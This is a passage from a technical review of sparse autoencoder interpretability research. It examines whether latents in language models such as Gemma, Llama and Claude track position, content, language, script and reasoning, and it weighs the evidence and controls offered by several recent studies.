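The choice of layer also limits what the experiment shows about position. In the GemmaScope SAE for layer 25, about 20% of the dense latents promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Another 40% or so lie largely in directions that have little direct effect on which token comes next. Up to 60% of the dense latents therefore belong to categories other than position. The sentence and paragraph latents are mostly in the first ten layers, so repeating the experiment at layer 5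 would test those latents more directly.

### Pairs of opposite latents

Many dense latents come in pairs whose decoder directions are almost exactly opposite. Sun and colleagues interpret such a pair as one line in the residual stream. Latents can't be negative, so an SAE needs two of them to represent a quantity v that can be positive or negative along a direction d:

v d = max(v, 0) d + max(−v, 0)(−d)

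If v falls from positive to negative over the course of a text, one latent is active early and the other late.

Gao and colleagues noticed opposite pairs in GPT-2 and conjectured that they were a failure of optimisation, in which one latent cancels unwanted activations of the other. That would require both latents to be active on the same token. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, apparently an earlier version of the study by Sun and colleagues, reports that most dense latents have an opposite that is never active on the same token. The latents in these pairs can't be cancelling each other, so the single-line explanation fits them better. The pairs in GPT-2 may still be different, since Gao and colleagues found that one latent in each pair looked uninterpretable.

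The workshop paper also found that SAEs with different random starting values had dense latents covering the same subspace, but the individual latents differed. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in their unstable latents. A positional latent may therefore reflect one of several possible ways to divide the positional information, which would be consistent with the mixing of sentence and paragraph distance.

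### Dense latents for parts of speech

Some other dense latents are closer to content. Sun and colleagues compared the activations of dense latents with the parts of speech in 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English texts. The best predictor of activation for many early-layer latents was whether the token was a "meaningful word" (a noun, proper noun, verb, adjective or adverb).

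Many of these latents had an AUC of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance. With yes-or-no data, the AUC is the average of the share of tokens activating the latent that are meaningful words and the share of tokens not activating it that are not meaningful words. If both shares were 80%, the latent would score 0.8.

These latents activate on content words regardless of what the words mean, so "bank" and "otter" would both activate one of them. They could help choose which tokens to look at when summarising a passage, although a part-of-speech tagger would do this more simply.

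### Latents whose meaning changes with the text

Sun and colleagues also describe context-binding latents, which are dense latents in the middle layers that seem to represent different ideas in different texts. One pair of opposite latents at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

These latents stay active over long runs of tokens, and the active member of the pair often switches when the topic changes. Sun and colleagues propose that the direction works like a register that stores which of a text's main ideas is current, and that it has no fixed meaning of its own.

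They tested this by steering. They gave Gemma 2 2B at least 400 tokens of text and collected phrases from that text that activated each latent in a pair. Then they generated one continuation without steering and one steered towards each latent. A language model judged each continuation as closer to the first latent's phrases, closer to the second's, or unclear. A steered continuation counted as a flip if the judgement changed from one latent to the other, and as a correct flip if it changed in the direction of the steering.

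If steering had no effect, about half the flips should be correct by chance. Sun and colleagues counted a latent as context-binding only if more than 75% of flips were correct. In two of their examples, 76.5% and 81.5% were correct.

They then asked the judge to compare the continuations with activating phrases from other texts. For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, in layers 12 to 17, the judge answered "unclear" in about 2–5% of cases when the phrases came from the same text and in 53–80% when they came from other texts. A latent with a fixed meaning, such as lending, should not show such a large difference, because phrases about lending from another text would still match a continuation about lending.

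Alternatively, the latents may have a fixed meaning that is too abstract for the judge to recognise. For example, one latent could mark background information and its opposite could mark the current event. Steering towards background information would then produce facts about the casino in one text and facts about healthcare in the other. The judge would probably recognise the match within a text, because the phrases share its vocabulary, but miss it between texts. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

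If a latent has an abstract meaning, a better label would solve the problem. If its meaning changes with the text, no fixed label can be right, and a probe that gives the latent the same weight in every text can't distinguish casinos from healthcare. To read the content, one would first have to work out what the latent stands for in that text.

For one layer-12 latent, examples from a single text led to specific automatic labels, such as "Mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet or their music", while examples from several texts led to vague ones, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts". The specific labels would be wrong for nearly every other text, although they look more informative.

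Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents they studied. Some of the rest could also represent content in a way that simple tests don't detect, and some may be mixtures with no clear meaning.

### How much the dense latents matter

Dense latents make up a much larger share of the latents active on a typical token than of the whole dictionary. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the 21 dense latents for initial letters are 20% of all dense latents, which implies a total of about 105, or 0.6% of the dictionary. Each dense latent is active on more than 10% of tokens, so on average more than ten are active on each token.

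This makes them easy to overlook in an evaluation, since a random sample of 200 latents from that dictionary would contain only one or two dense ones. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the average interpretability of uniformly sampled latents can therefore be misleading, because it does not penalise SAEs for latents that fire often but are hard to interpret. Weighting each latent by how often it fires would better reflect what someone reading the latents on a typical token would see.

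Training can also remove dense latents. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which trained SAEs on the Gemma 3 models, added a penalty on latents that fire very often. An aggressive version of the penalty removed every latent that was active on more than 10% of tokens.

A search for dense positional latents in such an SAE would find none, even if the model tracked position just as Gemma 2 does. Positional information might end up in several narrower latents, like those at GPT-2's input, which each cover a range of positions. It might also be lost in the reconstruction error or mixed into latents for tokens and content. The absence of dense positional latents is therefore not evidence that the SAE's latents carry no positional information.

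### Do the other latents ignore position?

Finding latents that track position does not show that the other latents are independent of position. Sun and colleagues ran their correlation test only on dense latents, which leaves out more than 99% of the dictionary at a layer like 25. The exact check at GPT-2's input covers the rest of the dictionary, but that layer has no context and therefore no content beyond the token itself.

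Extending the correlation test to every latent would help, but the results would be hard to interpret. A latent for academic references would correlate with position even if it responded only to content, because references come at the end of papers. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to move the same content to different positions.

For example, one could place the same paragraph after 50, 500 and 5,000 tokens of unrelated text and compare the latents on each of its tokens. Because the preceding text also changes the context, each distance would need many different preceding texts. A latent that ignores position should satisfy

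P(latent active | paragraph, distance) ≈ the same value at every distance

Gao and colleagues' padding-token check is a small version of this test. It should reveal a latent that depends on being at the first token, but would probably miss one whose activation changes gradually over hundreds of tokens.

Even a latent whose encoder direction is perpendicular to every position vector could fail the longer test. Suppose a TopK SAE keeps the 32 largest values, and a latent for lending always has a value of 2 on the word "lender". Early in a text, the 32nd largest value might be 1.5, so the latent is active. If later tokens have more features, as Gao and colleagues suggest, the 32nd largest value might rise to 2.5, and the latent would be inactive. Moving a paragraph about lenders from the start of a long document to the end could then remove lending from the paragraph's active latents and from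 any summary that pools them.

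## What stays active when the wording, language or script changes

Translating a paragraph is a harder test of invariance than moving it within a document, because translation changes the words and keeps only the meaning. A Russian sentence shares almost no tokens with its English original, so a latent that fires on both is probably responding to something other than vocabulary.

### One sentence in several forms

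In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) ran this test on Gemma 3 27B with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because its speakers write it in both Latin and Cyrillic, and a fixed table converts one into the other without loss. Changing the script therefore leaves the language, wording and meaning unchanged.

The sentences come from a collection of professional translations, about a third each from news articles, children's textbooks and travel guides. Each sentence appears in English, Russian and Serbian, with the Serbian written in both of its scripts. Each of these four versions also has a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, for a total of 3,600 texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases in English and translated them. Native speakers accepted 96% of the English paraphrases, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the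 Serbian, and corrected the rest.

Karne recorded which latents were active on the last token of each text, at all 62 layers. The SAEs come from Gemma Scope 2 and have 16,384 latents each.

### How much the active latents overlap

To compare two texts, Karne used the Jaccard index. If A and B are the sets of latents active on each text, the index is the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

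J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. If each text has n active latents, an index of J means that they share

s = 2nJ/(1 + J)

The last column of this table applies the formula to 15 active latents per text. The true number varies (it averaged 22 at layer 31), so the counts are only illustrative.

| What differs | Texts compared | Mean Jaccard index | Shared latents out of 15 |
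|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 | 12.7 |
| Wording | English original and English paraphrase | 0.63 | 11.6 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| Script, wording and language | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 8.4 |
| Meaning as well | English original and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 3.5 |

An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share about eight of 15 latents, while unrelated sentences share three or four. The overlap for the paraphrase peaks in the lower-middle layers at 0.57, or about 11 of 15 latents, and declines in later layers.

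The general pattern was similar in two smaller Gemma models, in Llama 3.1 8B and in a dictionary 16 times as wide, but the absolute numbers varied more. When only the script changed, the mean overlap was 0.48 in the Llama model and 0.73 in Gemma 3 27B.

The index can be below 1 even when the SAE has kept all of the content. Suppose a dictionary separated language from content perfectly, with three of each sentence's 15 active latents identifying the language and the other 12 representing the meaning. A sentence and its translation would share all 12 content latents but none of the language latents, so the index would be 12/18, or 0.67.

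### The last token is probably a full stop

Karne doesn't report which token comes last in these texts. The 20 English sentences in the paper's appendix all end in a full stop, one of them inside quotation marks. English, Russian and Serbian all use the same full stop, so in most comparisons the SAE was probably applied to the same token in both texts.

The overlap between English and Russian falls over the first layer or two before it rises towards its peak. This fits with the last tokens being the same in both languages. If they were different, the overlap should start low, because the vectors in the earliest layers contain little besides the token.

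A shared full stop raises the overlap for both related and unrelated texts. If three latents fired at the end of every sentence, whatever its topic, they would account for most of the 3.5 latents that unrelated sentences share. Without them, each text would have 12 active latents. Paraphrases would share 5.4 of these and unrelated sentences 0.5, so the two indices would fall to 0.29 and 0.02. The gap between paraphrases and unrelated sentences would remain, so the full stop can't explain it.

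The full stop limits what the remaining overlap can show. Bricken and colleagues found many latents for full stops, each in a different kind of text. A latent for full stops after sentences about skiing would fire on both the English and the Russian version of a skiing report, but not on the word "skier" in either. In the terms of the "bank" example, this would be a token-in-context latent, and Karne's comparison can't distinguish it from a content latent because the token never changes.

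The small effect of changing the script also becomes less surprising. The words are made of different tokens in the two alphabets, but the SAE reads the final full stop, which is the same token in both. Removing the final punctuation would be an easy check, since the last token would then usually differ between scripts and languages. Combining a text's tokens in another way would also avoid the problem, although Karne found that averaging over all the tokens gave erratic results across layers.

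### Same meaning or same topic?

Each unrelated sentence differs from its partner in topic and often in genre. If Karne chose them without regard to source, about two thirds would come from a different source than their partners, such as a travel guide instead of a news article. A latent for travel writing would then count towards the overlap between a sentence and its paraphrase, but usually not towards the baseline.

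The experiment is therefore good evidence that some latents respond to a text's topic in more than one language, but weaker evidence that they represent what the text claims. A stricter baseline would use sentences that share a topic but differ in meaning. Karne's instructions to the native speakers include such a pair, in which a committee votes to approve a budget in one sentence and to reject it in the other. If the active latents on these two sentences overlapped as much as those on two paraphrases, most of the overlap would come from the topic.

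The Russian paraphrases also keep every name and number, and many names sound alike in the two languages. A latent that activates on "Kennedy" in both alphabets has generalised across tokens, but this is easier than generalising across English and Russian mentions of a political adviser.

### How often single latents miss the same meaning

Overlap between sets of latents doesn't show whether any particular latent is reliable, so Karne also tested latents one at a time. The test covered latents whose labels describe content and that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence. Karne counted a miss when one of these latents was inactive on another version of the sentence.

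| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script | Unrelated Russian sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 76.8% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 82.1% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 96.0% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 95.1% |

At layer 53, the latents missed the Serbian versions 30.1% of the time on average, about four times as often as the English paraphrases. At layer 16, the ratio was only 1.4. The ratio rose partly because the English miss rate fell by half, from 14.8%. If the English rate had not changed, the ratio at layer 53 would have been about two.

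The selection also favours English and Russian, because every latent in the test had already fired on another wording of the sentence in each of those languages. Karne therefore treats the differences between languages as upper bounds. The difference between the two Serbian scripts is more convincing, since neither Serbian version was used in the selection. At layer 53, the latents failed to fire on the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as on the Latin one, even though the Russian sentences used to select them were also in Cyrillic.

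The gap between English paraphrases and Serbian versions was much larger in the smallest model Karne tested this way. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 1B, comparable latents missed 5.9% of the English paraphrases and 53.8% of the Serbian versions, a rate about nine times as high. At layer 41 of Gemma 3 12B, the Serbian rate was only about three times as high.

These figures probably understate how often an ordinary latent becomes inactive, because Karne's test begins with the latents that stayed active on the paraphrase. If an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share 8.4 latents out of 15, about 44% of the latents active on the English sentence are inactive on the paraphrase.

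### Labels that don't mention a language

The labels don't indicate where these latents fail. A layer 16 latent labeled "Banking and financial institutions" fired on the English, Russian and Serbian Cyrillic versions of a sentence about the only bank on some islands, but not on the Serbian Latin version. A layer 40 latent labeled "mice" missed a sentence about diabetic mice only when it was in Serbian Cyrillic. A compliance team using the banking latent to monitor Serbian documents would have no reason to expect that it can miss text in Latin script.

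Some of the misses instead reflect labels that don't fit everything the latent fires on. Karne examined 60 misses by hand and judged that 92% of the labels at least partly described the latent's strongest examples, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. For example, a latent labelled "emergency preparedness" had fired in English and Russian on a sentence about negotiations with prisoners. In such cases the label already didn't fit the English sentence, so the Serbian miss isn't a failure to detect the labelled concept.

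Miss rates were similar at most layers without the label filter, and the ratios between the two scripts were nearly the same when a second model, Gemini Flash Lite, wrote the labels. The gaps therefore seem to come from the latents rather than from how a particular model described them.

Karne links the misses to training data. English makes up 40–45% of the pages in a large web archive, Russian 6–7% and Serbian less than 0.3%. By an older estimate, Latin letters account for about 70% of Serbian usage. The miss rates follow the same order. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on four forms of text, two of which were used to select the latents. Serbian Cyrillic also takes about 15% more tokens than the same text in Latin letters. The number of extra tokens explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the scripts, but Karne didn't report the same check for the misses.

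The sets can overlap substantially even if individual latents are unreliable. Suppose five latents all respond to lending and each misses 30% of Serbian sentences about it. If the misses were independent, all five would miss the same sentence only 0.24% of the time. The misses probably aren't independent, since a sentence that the model represents poorly should affect all five latents. Karne suggests that a more general latent may fire in place of a missing one, but did not test this.

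### Natural and artificial scripts

Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, had already compared the Serbian scripts in a smaller study with 30 sentences and five sizes of Gemma 3. It also used the last token, but with wider dictionaries of 65,536 latents and only three or four layers per model. The mean Jaccard indices depended on the size of the model:

| Model | Same sentence in the two scripts | Sentence and paraphrase, both in Latin script | Unrelated sentences in the two scripts |
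|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 1B | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| 4B | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 12B | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| 27B | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

On average across the models, changing the script altered the active latents less than changing the wording did. In the smallest model, however, changing the script had the larger effect, and the order reversed only between the 1B and 4B models. The smallest model's latents also distinguished poorly between sentences, with an overlap of 0.42 even for unrelated ones.

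To test whether the models might have memorised pairs of identical sentences in the two alphabets, Karne compared an original in one script with a paraphrase in the other, a pairing that should be rare in training data. The overlap averaged 0.47, against 0.28 for unrelated sentences in the two scripts.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reached an apparently opposite result. According to Karne's summary, they found that text in a language usually written in a non-Latin script activates a largely different set of language-associated latents when it is written in Latin letters.

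The two results may be compatible, partly because they concern different latents. Karne counted every latent active on the last token, while Verma and colleagues' finding is about latents associated with a particular language. These language-associated latents may well respond to how the language is spelled, and they could all change with the script while the content latents stayed the same.

Some script changes are better than others for testing whether latents track meaning. People write Serbian in both Cyrillic and Latin, so the model has probably seen plenty of each. Romanised text is often artificial, although many people type Hindi in Latin letters online. If a model has rarely seen a language in Latin letters, its activations may not encode the text's meaning, and no SAE could then recover it.

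A failure on artificial text could therefore come from the model or from the SAE. Asking the model to translate the romanised sentences would help tell which. If it translates them correctly and the content latents are still inactive, the SAE is the more likely cause. Success on natural text is easier because the model has had the chance to learn each script separately and connect them, so it doesn't show that the latents would stay active with an unfamiliar spelling.

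### Latents that belong to one language

The activity of some latents changes with the language because they represent the language. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, searched for such latents in Llama 3.2 1B using text in 15 languages. A latent had to be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of texts in one language, and less than half as often in every other language. For example, a latent active on 40% of French tokens could qualify if it were active on 15% of Italian tokens, but not on 25%.

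Only 540 of about two million latents qualified, mostly in the middle and late layers. Latents shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early and middle layers. This broadly agrees with the decline in overlap between Serbian and Russian in the second half of Gemma 3 27B, although Andrylie and colleagues used SAEs for the feed-forward output rather than the residual stream.

The 540 latents identified the language of new texts about as well as fastText, a standard tool for the task. Suppressing a language's latents made the model worse at predicting text in that language, with relatively little effect on other languages. Language information is therefore at least partly in its own latents, as expected if the dictionary separates language from content.

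Content latents that work in only one language could be common without appearing among the 540. For example, a latent for lending that fired only in French would be inactive in most French texts, so it would fail the 98% requirement.

Labels can be misleading here too. Andrylie and colleagues show two latents that are specific to English, though English doesn't appear in either label. One is labeled as conversational fragments and filler words, and the other as numbers, dates and conjunctions in formal writing.

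### New texts that resemble a latent's own examples

A latent can also miss texts in the same language that closely resemble the ones it fires on. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short excerpts that activate a latent and had it write ten similar ones. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new excerpts that activate it. The method doesn't use a label for the latent, so an inaccurate label can't affect the score.

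In a GemmaScope SAE with about a million latents, most latents scored well. Of 1,347 that also had high interpretability scores, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. Human judges rated 62 new texts that had failed to activate their latent, to check whether they were good imitations. They judged 79% indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of a control group of real activating excerpts.

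A low score is therefore good evidence that a latent misses texts it seems to cover, but a high score doesn't show that the latent represents content. In one illustration, the original and new excerpts all contain the word "watermelon". A latent that fires only on that token would score 100%, even though it would never fire on a description of the fruit that avoids the word.

Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries got wider, from 92–94% with 65,000 latents to 85–87% with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in smaller dictionaries of seven different types. Absorption could explain this drop, since it leaves gaps in a latent's range that its examples don't reveal. Feature splitting alone doesn't explain it, because a narrower latent also has narrower examples, which the new texts should imitate.

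The analysis excluded latents that were too rare or that stopped firing when the excerpt was cut to ten tokens on either side. This removed about half of the latents in the narrower GemmaScope dictionaries and 79% in the widest, so the averages for different widths cover different kinds of latents. It also removed many latents that depend on longer context, which are the most likely to represent what a passage is about.

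### Paraphrases and the TopK cutoff

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often latents in TopK SAEs stay active when GPT-4o paraphrases a text. They trained SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small in three widths and with three values of k, the maximum number of active latents. They report results mainly for "rare" latents, which are active on 0.5–5% of tokens:

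| Setting varied | Values | Share of rare latents that stay active |
|---|---|---|
| k | 32, 64, 128 | 64.5%, 59.1%, 49.7% |
| Width | 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 57.5%, 58.9%, 57.0% |

A larger k improved reconstruction but made rare latents less stable. Dictionary width had little effect. These results seem to conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries and higher in those with more active latents.

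The results on width may disagree because the studies tested different ranges. Huang and colleagues' widest dictionary has about a fifth as many latents as the narrowest GemmaScope one. In their own check on Gemma 2 9B, quadrupling the width to 65,536 at a fixed k lowered the figure for rare latents from 67.2% to 64.7%, which is at least in the same direction.

The findings on the number of active latents may conflict because the studies test different activations. Suppose a latent needs a score of 3 to be among the top 32 and 1 to be among the top 128. If rewording lowers a latent's score from 6 to 2, it drops out at k = 32 but stays active at k = 128. If rewording lowers another latent's score from 1.2 to 0.8, it drops out at k = 128 but was never active at k = 32. Tian and colleagues built their new texts mainly from strong examples, like the first case, while Huang and colleagues counted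 every active latent, including barely active ones like the second. A larger k could therefore help strongly active latents stay active and still lower average stability by adding weak ones.

Their data on individual activations fit this explanation. With k = 128, the latents closest to the cutoff, which ranked about 120th on average, dropped out after a paraphrase 94% of the time. Those furthest above it, which ranked about 10th on average, dropped out only 0.6% of the time. The strongest few latents on a text would therefore look much more stable than the full set of 128.

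Huang and colleagues also tried a training term that keeps a text's active latents above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. On new texts, it raised the share of rare latents that stayed active from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no loss in reconstruction. It didn't help on Gemma 2 9B.

Two features of the experiment limit how far these numbers apply to ordinary use. Huang and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a text before passing the result to the SAE, which was trained mostly on vectors from single tokens. They also defined rare latents as those active on 0.5–5% of tokens. About 74% of the working latents in the largest dictionary fire less often than that, so the comparison excludes them, and it would almost certainly exclude a latent for insurance fraud.

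### The same latent in prose and in drawings

The clearest examples of latents that stay active across different tokens come from pictures made of text. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, examined Anthropic's Claude models on ASCII art, which arranges keyboard characters into a picture, and SVG, a code that describes shapes, such as a circle with a given centre and radius. They removed all comments that might name the objects.

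One latent in Claude 3.5 Haiku fired on descriptions of eyes in several languages, on the "@" signs used as eyes in an ASCII face, and on the code for the circles used as eyes in an SVG face. This latent can't be tracking a single token, even one in a particular context, because "@" and "eyes" are different tokens with no spelling in common. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had latents for mouths and noses that also fired on both kinds of drawing.

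These latents depend heavily on context. The eye latent activated on an "@" sign only if at least the top of a head came before it, and in the SVG face only after a circle for the outline of the head. One would want a content latent to behave this way, since a black circle represents an eye only when it is part of a face.

The latents could also fire on the wrong part of a drawing. In a drawing of a dog, the eye latent also fired weakly on the ears and nose. When Tarng and colleagues moved the curves that formed the mouth elsewhere in the code, the mouth latent fired most strongly on the dog's red collar.

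Steering gave some evidence that the model uses such latents. Researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to draw a face in the style of a smiling one, but they suppressed a latent that promotes the word "smile", and the new face frowned. Strengthening a latent that promotes "cat" added ears and whiskers. The researchers had found both latents using ordinary sentences, and steering them changed the drawings as expected.

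These findings all come from selected examples. Tarng and colleagues call the work preliminary and give no rates, so it shows that such latents exist, but not how common they are or how often they fail to activate on an eye.

The order of the code also matters, even when the picture barely changes. In one human-made drawing of a dog, the circle for the nose came before the eyes in the code, and no nose latent fired. Moving the circle after the eyes made a nose latent fire. This may not be a flaw in the SAE, since a circle with no face before it could be almost anything.

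## Planted tokens, untrained networks and random dictionaries

For most latents, the evidence of meaning is weaker than for the eye latent in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The evidence may be that a latent fires more on one kind of text than on another, has a label that scores well, or helps a probe classify texts. Controls can show whether the same evidence appears where the meaning is absent, such as in an unrelated text with a few planted words or in an untrained network.

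### Choosing "reasoning" latents by contrast

Ma and colleagues, whose theorem gave a reason to distrust finding reasoning latents by contrast, tested that method on six language models. They took reasoning texts from two collections, one of hard mathematics problems with worked solutions and one of questions on many subjects with written-out thinking, and used general web text for comparison. They sampled 1,000 texts from each collection, cut each to 64 tokens and recorded each latent's highest activation in each text.

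They then ranked the latents by Cohen's d, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

d = (mean on reasoning texts − mean on other texts) / pooled standard deviation

The 100 latents with the highest d became the candidates. Their average d was between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main experiments. If activations followed a bell curve, a d of 1 would mean that a random reasoning text activates the latent more than a random web text does about 76% of the time.

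A latent that responds to numbers and symbols in worked solutions, or to phrases such as "I need to figure out", could rank highly without responding to reasoning. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 latents were the same for both collections. A latent for reasoning in general should rank highly for both, so many candidates probably respond to something specific to one collection. However, a strict cutoff at 100 exaggerates the difference.

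### Planting trigger tokens

For each candidate latent, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that activated it most strongly in the reasoning texts. They planted a few of these tokens in 64-token passages of web text and measured how much the latent's highest activation rose. Unlike most counts of token latents, this test starts from the token and puts it in an unfamiliar context.

They tried eight ways of planting the tokens. Some put three tokens at the start of the passage, scattered them through it or replaced existing words. Others inserted common two- or three-token phrases. For each latent they kept the method with the largest effect, comparing 500 passages with planted tokens to 500 without:

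| Class | Cohen's d | How often a passage with planted tokens activates the latent more than one without |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | at least 71% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 64–71% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 56–64% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | usually below 56% |

The last column again assumes a bell curve, and 50% would mean no effect.

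The experiment covered 22 configurations, which differed in model, layer, text collection or ranking method. The headline result is that 45–90% of candidates responded at least weakly to the planted tokens. That is the range for the 14 main configurations, and the other eight extend it to 43–96%. Pooling the layers and both collections shows how much the models differ:

| Model | Candidates | Large effect | At least a weak effect |
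|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 600 | 53% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 600 | 37% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 200 | 36% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 200 | 32% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 178 | 7% | 44% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 200 | 2% | 50% |

In Gemma 2 2B, half of the candidates responded, but almost none strongly. Across the 14 main configurations, 74% of candidates showed at least a weak effect and 44% showed a large one. The 44% figure is the better estimate of how many candidates a few tokens can drive.

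### How much the planted tokens explain

Keeping the largest of eight effects could make noise look like a response, but this probably happened rarely. If planting tokens had no effect, a single method would reach a d of 0.2 by chance for about one latent in 1,250, and at least one of the eight methods would do so for fewer than one in 100.

A bigger problem is that the planted passages are compared with untouched ones. In one configuration, planting the tokens at the start was the most effective method for about 70% of latents. But three arbitrary tokens at the start would also disrupt a passage, and some latents may respond to that disruption rather than to the particular tokens. The supposed pronoun latents were misread in a similar way, since they actually responded to the first token of the input. Planting unrelated tokens in the same places would separate the two effects.

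How closely planted tokens match the activation levels of reasoning texts depends on whether one compares means or medians. In the same configuration, layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B with the mathematics texts, the mean activation was 417 on untouched passages, 550 with planted tokens and 558 on reasoning texts, so the tokens reproduced 94% of the difference between untouched passages and reasoning texts. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by that measure the tokens reproduced only 36%. A few latents with very large activations probably dominate the means.

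A latent that responds to a planted "therefore" might also respond to reasoning that never uses the word. The test can show that a latent isn't selective for reasoning, but not whether it stays active when the wording changes.

The percentages don't apply to a whole dictionary either, because choosing candidates by contrast favours latents for words that recur in nearly every reasoning text. A latent for one kind of inference, such as proof by contradiction, would activate on few of the texts and so might not rank in the top 100.

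### Counterexamples and paraphrases

Ma and colleagues next examined the context-dependent candidates, which hardly responded to planted tokens. They took up to 20 from each configuration, for a total of 248 across the 14 main ones, and used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, to look for failures.

Gemini received a latent's top tokens and several texts that activated it, and proposed a description of what the latent detects. It then wrote five texts that fitted the description but contained no reasoning, and five paraphrases of reasoning texts that had strongly activated the latent. A text without reasoning counted as a failure if the latent's activation was at least half its maximum on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted as a failure if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search stopped once it had three failures of each kind, or after ten rounds.

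None of the 248 latents met the criteria for a genuine reasoning latent. Neither did any of 126 others from the remaining configurations.

One latent fired on first-person planning, such as "First, I should consider". It also fired on a description of someone stocking a break room "comprehensively" and "thoroughly", but not on a paraphrase that worked out how many stickers Jane has left after giving away four of her seven. This failure is convincing because the paraphrase still contains the subtraction.

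Other examples are less convincing. One original text seems to describe a writer deciding which recent advances in AI to mention, while its paraphrase only states that generative AI is advancing rapidly. The paraphrase leaves out the deliberation, so a latent for deliberation should stop firing. Gemini also classed instructions for crossing a mountain pass as text without reasoning, although they explain what hikers must do first and what comes next. A latent for planning could correctly fire on them.

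Gemini both wrote the test texts and made the final classification, so these borderline cases affect the result of zero. But the failures were easy to find. Of the 153 latents for which Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds, 75% needed at most two. For those latents, Gemini found at least three failures of each kind in no more than ten attempts, though it wrote every attempt to cause a failure.

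Ma and colleagues did not run the search on latents for ordinary topics, so it is hard to judge how strict it is. Claude's mouth latent, which fired most strongly on a dog's collar after a change to the drawing code, might also have failed.

Reasoning may also be harder to isolate than a topic. Many individual words in an article about lending indicate its topic, whereas reasoning develops over a long stretch of text, and these passages had only 64 tokens. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that information about reasoning could be spread over many latents. Their experiment is good evidence against calling something a reasoning latent because of a contrast alone, but weak evidence about latents for topics such as lending or bridges.

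They also tried steering Gemma 3 12B with its top three candidates, and none improved its score on either of two benchmarks. In the worst case, its score on a set of four-option science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing would give 25%, so the intervention probably disrupted the model's answers in general, and the drop is weak evidence about what the latent represents.

### Training SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

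A more drastic control removes the language model's training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then did the same with several altered versions of each model:

- One version replaced every weight with a random number. Each matrix kept the mean and variance it had after training.
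- Another version randomised the internal layers but kept the trained token embeddings and output weights.
- A third used the weights that the model had before training began.
- The control kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, so "bank" never had the same vector twice.

For each SAE, 100 latents were labelled, and the labels were scored mainly by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. For the largest model, scores from the random networks overlapped with those from the trained one, while the control scored near chance. The SAEs also reconstructed activations from the random networks about as well as those from the trained one.

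The gap between trained and randomised models was wider for small models, because randomised versions of the 70-million-parameter model scored relatively low. Bricken and colleagues had also found that such scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. The scores therefore seem least able to distinguish trained from randomised models at the larger sizes in the range.

High scores appeared wherever a token had a consistent vector, whether or not the network had learned anything. This makes sense for fuzzing, since a label such as "the word 'bank'" identifies exactly which tokens to mark. But the control is less informative than it looks, because its activations were unrelated to the text and no label could have predicted them.

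The version with trained embeddings is also a weaker test than the fully random ones. Trained embeddings of related words tend to be similar, so an SAE could learn a latent shared by "lender" and "creditor" even with random later layers. In a fully random network, the vectors for those two words are as unrelated as those for "lender" and "otter".

### Token entropy by layer

Heap and colleagues expected the trained networks to have more abstract latents despite the similar scores. As a rough measure, they used a version of token entropy weighted by activation, which is low for latents that respond to few tokens. Combined with the label scores, it separates the networks better than either measure does alone:

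| Network | Label score | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | high | rises with depth |
| Random weights | similar in the largest model | mostly lower, without the rise |
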